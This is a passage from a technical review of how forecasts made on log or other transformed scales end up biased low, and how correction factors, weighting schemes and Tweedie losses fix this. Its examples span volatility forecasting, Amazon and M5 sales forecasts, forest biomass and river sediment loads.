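The most useful comparison would use earlier data to decide whether to correct each model at each horizon, as a forecaster would. Brini's evidence suggests that this would usually mean rescaling by past ratios at one day for models with a clear shortfall, and not rescaling at 22 days. Reporting the uncorrected results as well would show how much of a model's accuracy depends on having a record of past forecasts and outcomes.

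The best level also depends on the decision. Brini considers an investor who adjusts a position each day to keep its volatility constant, and whose utility depends on √R − R/2, where R is realized variance divided by the forecast. The variance forecast that maximizes expected utility is (E[σ²]/E[σ])², where σ is volatility. This is higher than the mean variance, which is the forecast that minimizes QLIKE. With normal log errors and v = 0.08, it is about 8 percent higher. The amounts of money at stake are small. Before trading costs, TTM's one-day forecasts were worth 2.1 basis points of wealth a year more than Log-HAR's, and a perfect forecast would have been worth 45.5.

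## Level corrections in demand and environmental prediction

Volatility forecasters mostly score each forecast separately, but retailers, foresters and hydrologists usually need a total, such as the sales of a product range, the weight of a forest stand or the sediment a river carries in a year. Their correction factors also vary far more, from about 1.01 for the stems of young pines to more than 5 for river sediment. The factor for one-day variances is about 1.1.

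### Why small shortfalls matter in a total

Random errors partly cancel when a planner adds up item forecasts, but a shared bias does not. Suppose every forecast is 10 percent too low, and random errors have a standard deviation of 50 percent of mean sales. For a single item, the bias only raises the root mean squared error from 50 to 51 percent of mean sales. For 10,000 equally large items with independent errors, the random error of the total falls to 0.5 percent of total mean sales, but the shortfall stays at 10 percent.

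Errors are rarely independent, because a holiday or a price cut affects many items at once. With a correlation of just 0.05 between the errors of any two items, the random error of the total would be about 11 percent. The bias is then hard to detect in any one month, but it recurs every month. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) cites Ma and Fildes's finding that in M5, a competition to forecast Walmart's sales, shared errors made the totals from leading entries unreliable from one test period to the next.

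Adding up medians can greatly underestimate total sales when items sell rarely. If an item sells nothing on 60 percent of days and five units on the rest, its median is zero and its mean is two. A thousand such items sell about 2,000 units a day, but their medians add up to zero. Such data are common. In the business marketplace that Islam and Mohammed studied, about 73.5 percent of the monthly values for individual buyers were zero or missing.

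### Under-forecasting at Amazon

More describes models that predict daily sales of individual Amazon devices 6 to 12 months ahead. Days such as Black Friday make these sales strongly right-skewed, and models trained directly on sales with squared error did badly. Amazon's forecasters therefore trained on log sales or, in one case, square-root sales. The resulting linear regressions, random forests, boosted models, neural networks and time series models all under-forecast in several regions. More attributes the shortfall to retransformation bias, which makes forecasts too low when either transformation is simply inverted.

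Constant correction factors did not fully remove the bias. For one product, the variance-based and smearing factors were 1.29 and 1.27 for a boosted linear model, and both were 1.07 for boosted trees. Even on the training data, smearing removed only about half of the bias. The remaining shortfall was largest where actual sales were high, as it would be even with ideal forecasts, which are too low on days when sales turn out unusually high. But the necessary factor also rose with predicted sales, which this effect cannot explain.

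More proposes two other corrections. One changes the weights in the log regression:

1. Fit the log model with equal weights on all past observations.
2. Refit it with weights that increase with sales, trying log sales, then the square root of sales, then sales.
3. Keep the weights that give the lowest forecast error and bias.

Giving more weight to observations with high sales pulls the log forecast up, which offsets the bias from exponentiating it. More chooses the weights by trial, but the exact weights can be derived if log errors are normal. Weighting by sales to the power k moves the weighted mean of log sales from m to m + kv, where v is the error variance. The log of mean sales is m + v/2, so k should be ½, and each observation is weighted by the square root of its sales. The forecaster does not need to estimate v, which can differ between products if the model is flexible enough.

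The table shows results for forecasts of one product made 12 weeks ahead. Each figure is a multiple of the corresponding figure for a benchmark regression on another product. A negative bias means under-forecasting.

| Weights | Linear model: bias | Linear model: error | Trees: bias | Trees: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.63 | 0.94 | −0.89 | 0.58 |
| Log sales | −0.26 | 0.68 | −0.53 | 0.50 |
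| Square root of sales | 0.68 | 0.68 | −0.58 | 0.52 |
| Sales | 2.00 | 0.84 | −0.21 | 0.46 |

Square-root weights, which More says Amazon mostly used in production, left the linear forecasts too high and the tree forecasts too low. Other model errors must therefore also have mattered, and the best weights partly compensated for them.

More's other method is a form of level matching with a separate factor for each level of sales:

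1. Exponentiate the log model's fitted values for the training data.
2. Group them into bins two log units wide.
3. In each bin, divide mean actual sales by the mean prediction.
4. Multiply each new forecast by the factor for its bin.

For the product whose smearing factors are given above, the tree model's factors rose from 1.02 in the lowest bin to 1.69 in the highest, while the linear model's factor reached 2.53.

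### How much the Amazon corrections helped

More reports improvements of "up to 50%" in the weighted percentage error, which is the sum of the absolute errors in each item's total sales over the forecast horizon, divided by total sales. It does not measure the accuracy of the grand total. In the one case More gives in absolute terms, the binned correction lowered this error from 39 to 25 percent of sales. This is a reduction of 36 percent, although More calls it a 56 percent improvement.

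The results varied widely. The next table shows the error before and after the binned correction for one type of device in two regions, again relative to the benchmark.

| Region and model | 6 weeks ahead | 12 weeks ahead | 24 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region I, linear | 0.75 → 0.65 | 0.72 → 0.62 | 0.48 → 0.30 |
| Region I, trees | 0.75 → 0.56 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.64 → 0.36 |
| Region II, linear | 0.58 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.72 | 0.39 → 1.39 |
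| Region II, trees | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.39 → 0.45 |

In region II, the correction more than tripled the linear model's error at 24 weeks. According to More, some bins may have contained too little data. A simpler problem is that the 24-week forecasts were already too high, so any upward correction would have made their bias worse. The correction factors could not reflect this because they came from fitted values, not 24-week forecasts.

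### Modelling the mean directly

A forecaster can avoid back-transformation by fitting mean sales directly. With a log link, the model predicts log μ, where μ is mean sales, and the fitting procedure exponentiates this prediction before comparing it with actual sales. In the earlier example of sales of 50, 100 or 200 units, a regression on log sales gives log 100, while a log-link model gives log 116.7, the log of the mean.

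This works only with a loss that is lowest at the mean. Many sales forecasters use the Tweedie loss, which *Forecasting intermittent time series with Gaussian Processes and Tweedie likelihood* (2025) gives as

L = −y·μ^(1 − p)/(1 − p) + μ^(2 − p)/(2 − p)

The derivative of the Tweedie loss with respect to μ is (μ − y)/μ^p, which averages zero when μ is the conditional mean, for any p. Apart from constants, the loss is squared error at p = 0 and approaches the Poisson loss as p approaches 1 and QLIKE as p approaches 2. For p between 1 and 2, the Tweedie distribution has some probability at exactly zero and a continuous right-skewed part above it, so it suits sales of items that often don't sell.

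The choice of p still affects the forecasts because it changes how much weight each error gets in fitting. With a log link and an intercept, p = 1 makes total fitted sales equal total actual sales in the training data. A higher p gives less weight to errors on large forecasts, so a model that misses holiday peaks can leave the total too low. This may explain why More's Tweedie forecasts generally fell as p rose from 1.1 to 1.9. More attributes the pattern to the shape of the loss, but the same forecast minimizes the loss for every p.

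In More's tests on data from June 2020 to February 2021, Tweedie models usually worked best with p between 1.1 and 1.3. At 12 weeks, Tweedie with p = 1.1 had a lower error than the uncorrected log model in four of six cases and than the log model with square-root weights in three of seven. It was therefore a good alternative to a corrected log model, but not clearly better. Training on sales with squared error was much worse. In one case, its 12-week error was 1.22, compared with 0.60 for Tweedie and 0.63 for the weighted log model.

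Direct modelling also has drawbacks. Crawford (1991), in *Estimation of suspended-sediment rating curves and mean suspended-sediment loads*, points out that the fitting is iterative and may not converge, and that errors usually differ in size across the range of the data. In Crawford's simulations, direct least squares gave less accurate river loads than a bias-corrected log regression. Weighting the observations fixed most of this, but the right weights can be hard to find. *Minimizing bias in biomass allometry* reports that direct fits that assume equally large errors for all trees can bias the estimated biomass of young forests by up to 100 percent. The Tweedie loss also does not supply a reliable forecast distribution, because its usual form omits part of the Tweedie density, which shortens the tails.

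Totals can also be too low for a reason that the Tweedie loss cannot fix. Islam and Mohammed recently trained boosted trees on individual series and used them to forecast the total directly. In the marketplace data, the forecasts were 30 to 50 times too low because trees cannot predict far beyond the largest values in their training data. Scaling each series to a comparable size before training solved the problem, but a multiplier that used no outside forecast of the total did not. Adding up item forecasts also avoids this failure.

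### Multipliers in the M5 competition

*M5 accuracy competition* describes how entrants submitted 30,490 forecasts, one for each product in each store, which the organisers added up to get forecasts at higher levels of aggregation. The score gave each of the 12 aggregation levels equal weight, so the single series for total sales counted as much as all 30,490 product-store series together. An entrant could therefore gain a lot by getting the overall level of sales right.

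The second-placed entry did this with a multiplier inside the training loss. In Anderer and Li (2021), *Hierarchical forecasting with a top-down alignment of independent level forecasts*, boosted trees forecast the items while a neural network separately forecast total sales. The trees minimized squared error, but with the gradient for under-forecasts multiplied by a number λ. Anderer tried different values of λ to find the one that brought the sum of the item forecasts closest to the network's forecast. The final entry averaged five models with values of λ around the best one.

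λ changes some forecasts by a larger percentage than others, whereas a scaling factor changes them all by the same percentage. With λ = 1.1, the best forecast for an item that sells 5 units with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing rises from 1 to 1.08, but the best forecast for an item that sells 9 or 11 units with equal probability rises only from 10 to 10.05. Most of the adjustment therefore goes to the most uncertain items, whether or not they caused the shortfall.

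The method came second on the final test data, and the alignment used no outcomes from the test period. But the ranking does not show how much λ contributed. The multiplier was not correcting retransformation bias, because the trees were trained on untransformed sales. The trees had no past sales among their inputs, so the network may have supplied missing information about recent changes in level. Islam and Mohammed report that the fifth-placed entry also used multipliers tied to a separate model of higher-level sales. One test period is limited evidence for either entry, given the instability that Ma and Fildes found.

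### Ratio corrections in forestry

Foresters estimate tree weights by regressing log weight on log diameter in a sample of felled trees and applying the equation to the whole stand. Baskerville (1972) warned in *Use of logarithmic regression in the estimation of plant biomass* that most earlier estimates of this kind had a bias of 10 to 20 percent.

The variance-based correction often failed to fix the bias. In *Above-ground weight of forest plots*, Madgwick (1983) repeatedly drew samples of five trees from each of nine plots with known total weights. The correction increased the average error from 0.5 to 7.1 percent for foliage and from 1.4 to 2.9 percent for stems. Samples with an unusual tree had a large residual variance, and the correction then raised estimates that were often already too high. With so few trees, noise in the coefficients also offsets part of the bias, perhaps 2 or 3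 percentage points for foliage.

In 1991, Snowdon proposed to estimate the correction from the sample as

(sum of observed weights)/(sum of exponentiated fitted weights)

This is a ratio of means, so large trees count most. Snowdon (1992), in *Ratio methods for estimating forest biomass*, shows that the corrected estimate can be simplified. If the regression is log y = a + b·log x, then exp(a) appears in both the forecast and the correction and cancels, which leaves

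estimated total = (sum of x^b over the stand) × (sum of y in the sample)/(sum of x^b in the sample)

The log regression therefore supplies only the exponent b, and the observed weights set the level.

Snowdon tested the method on seven stands of pine with known weights, drawing 10,000 samples of ten trees for each combination of stand and tree part. With random sampling, the average bias was between −0.7 and 3.3 percent. When a tree's chance of selection was proportional to its size, the average bias was between −0.6 and 1.2 percent, while estimates from a simple ratio of weight to stem cross-sectional area were up to 10.3 percent too high. A single estimate was still typically off by 4 to 9 percent, so bias was only a small part of the error.

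These results are encouraging, but the test is easier than forecasting because the sampled trees come from the same stand as the trees whose weight the forester wants to estimate. The error variances in the stands were also small, from 0.019 to 0.136, which implies a bias of only 1 to 7 percent before correction if the errors are normal.

The ratio also requires the original data, which many users of published equations do not have. For such cases, Strimbu (2012), in *Correction for bias of models with lognormal distributed variables*, recommends either the variance-based correction or simulating the residuals from published summary statistics. The variance-based factor is exp(s²/2) for natural logarithms but exp(2.651s²) for common (base 10) logarithms, so users need to check which one the equation uses.

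### River loads

Hydrologists estimate how much sediment a river carries from a rating curve, usually a regression of log sediment concentration on log streamflow. They apply the curve to a continuous streamflow record and add up the results. Cohn, DeLong and colleagues (1989), in *Estimating constituent loads*, state that retransformation bias can make these totals up to 50 percent too low. They recommend an exactly unbiased estimator, which performs well if the log-linear model is correct.

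Early tests of simpler corrections gave conflicting results. Walling and Webb (1988), in *The reliability of rating curve estimates of suspended sediment yield*, describe studies in which corrected loads were within about 10 percent of measured or published loads. At Grave Creek in British Columbia, however, the variance-based correction turned an average underestimate of 39 percent into an average overestimate of 91 percent.

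Walling and Webb then tested both corrections on three rivers in Devon, England, where continuous monitoring gave the actual loads. They fitted rating curves to 50 simulated sets of weekly samples, with and without extra samples from floods. The table shows the average estimate as a percentage of the actual load.

| River and sampling | Uncorrected | Variance-based correction | Smearing |
|---|---|---|---|
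| Dart, weekly | 4% | 9% | 21% |
| Dart, weekly plus floods | 6% | 22% | 34% |
| Creedy, weekly | 19% | 50% | 60% |
| Creedy, weekly plus floods | 29% | 75% | 82% |
| Exe, weekly | 7% | 25% | 43% |
| Exe, weekly plus floods | 19% | 116% | 86% |

Both corrections helped, and smearing was closer to the actual load in every row, but most estimates remained far too low. Poor sampling was only part of the reason. Even when Walling and Webb fitted the curves to every hourly value, the variance-based correction gave just 9, 48 and 22 percent of the actual loads of the Dart, Creedy and Exe. A straight line on the log scale was the wrong model, because the same streamflow can carry very different amounts of sediment depending on the season, whether a flood is rising or falling, and whether earlier floods have already washed the sediment away.

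Smearing cannot correct this because it weights every sample equally, while floods carry most of the load. A ratio of observed to predicted loads, like Snowdon's, would give floods more weight and could offset some of the model's error. But the ratio would depend on very few observations. The Dart carries 75 percent of its sediment in about 1 percent of the time, or four days a year, so weekly sampling would include such a day only about once every two years.
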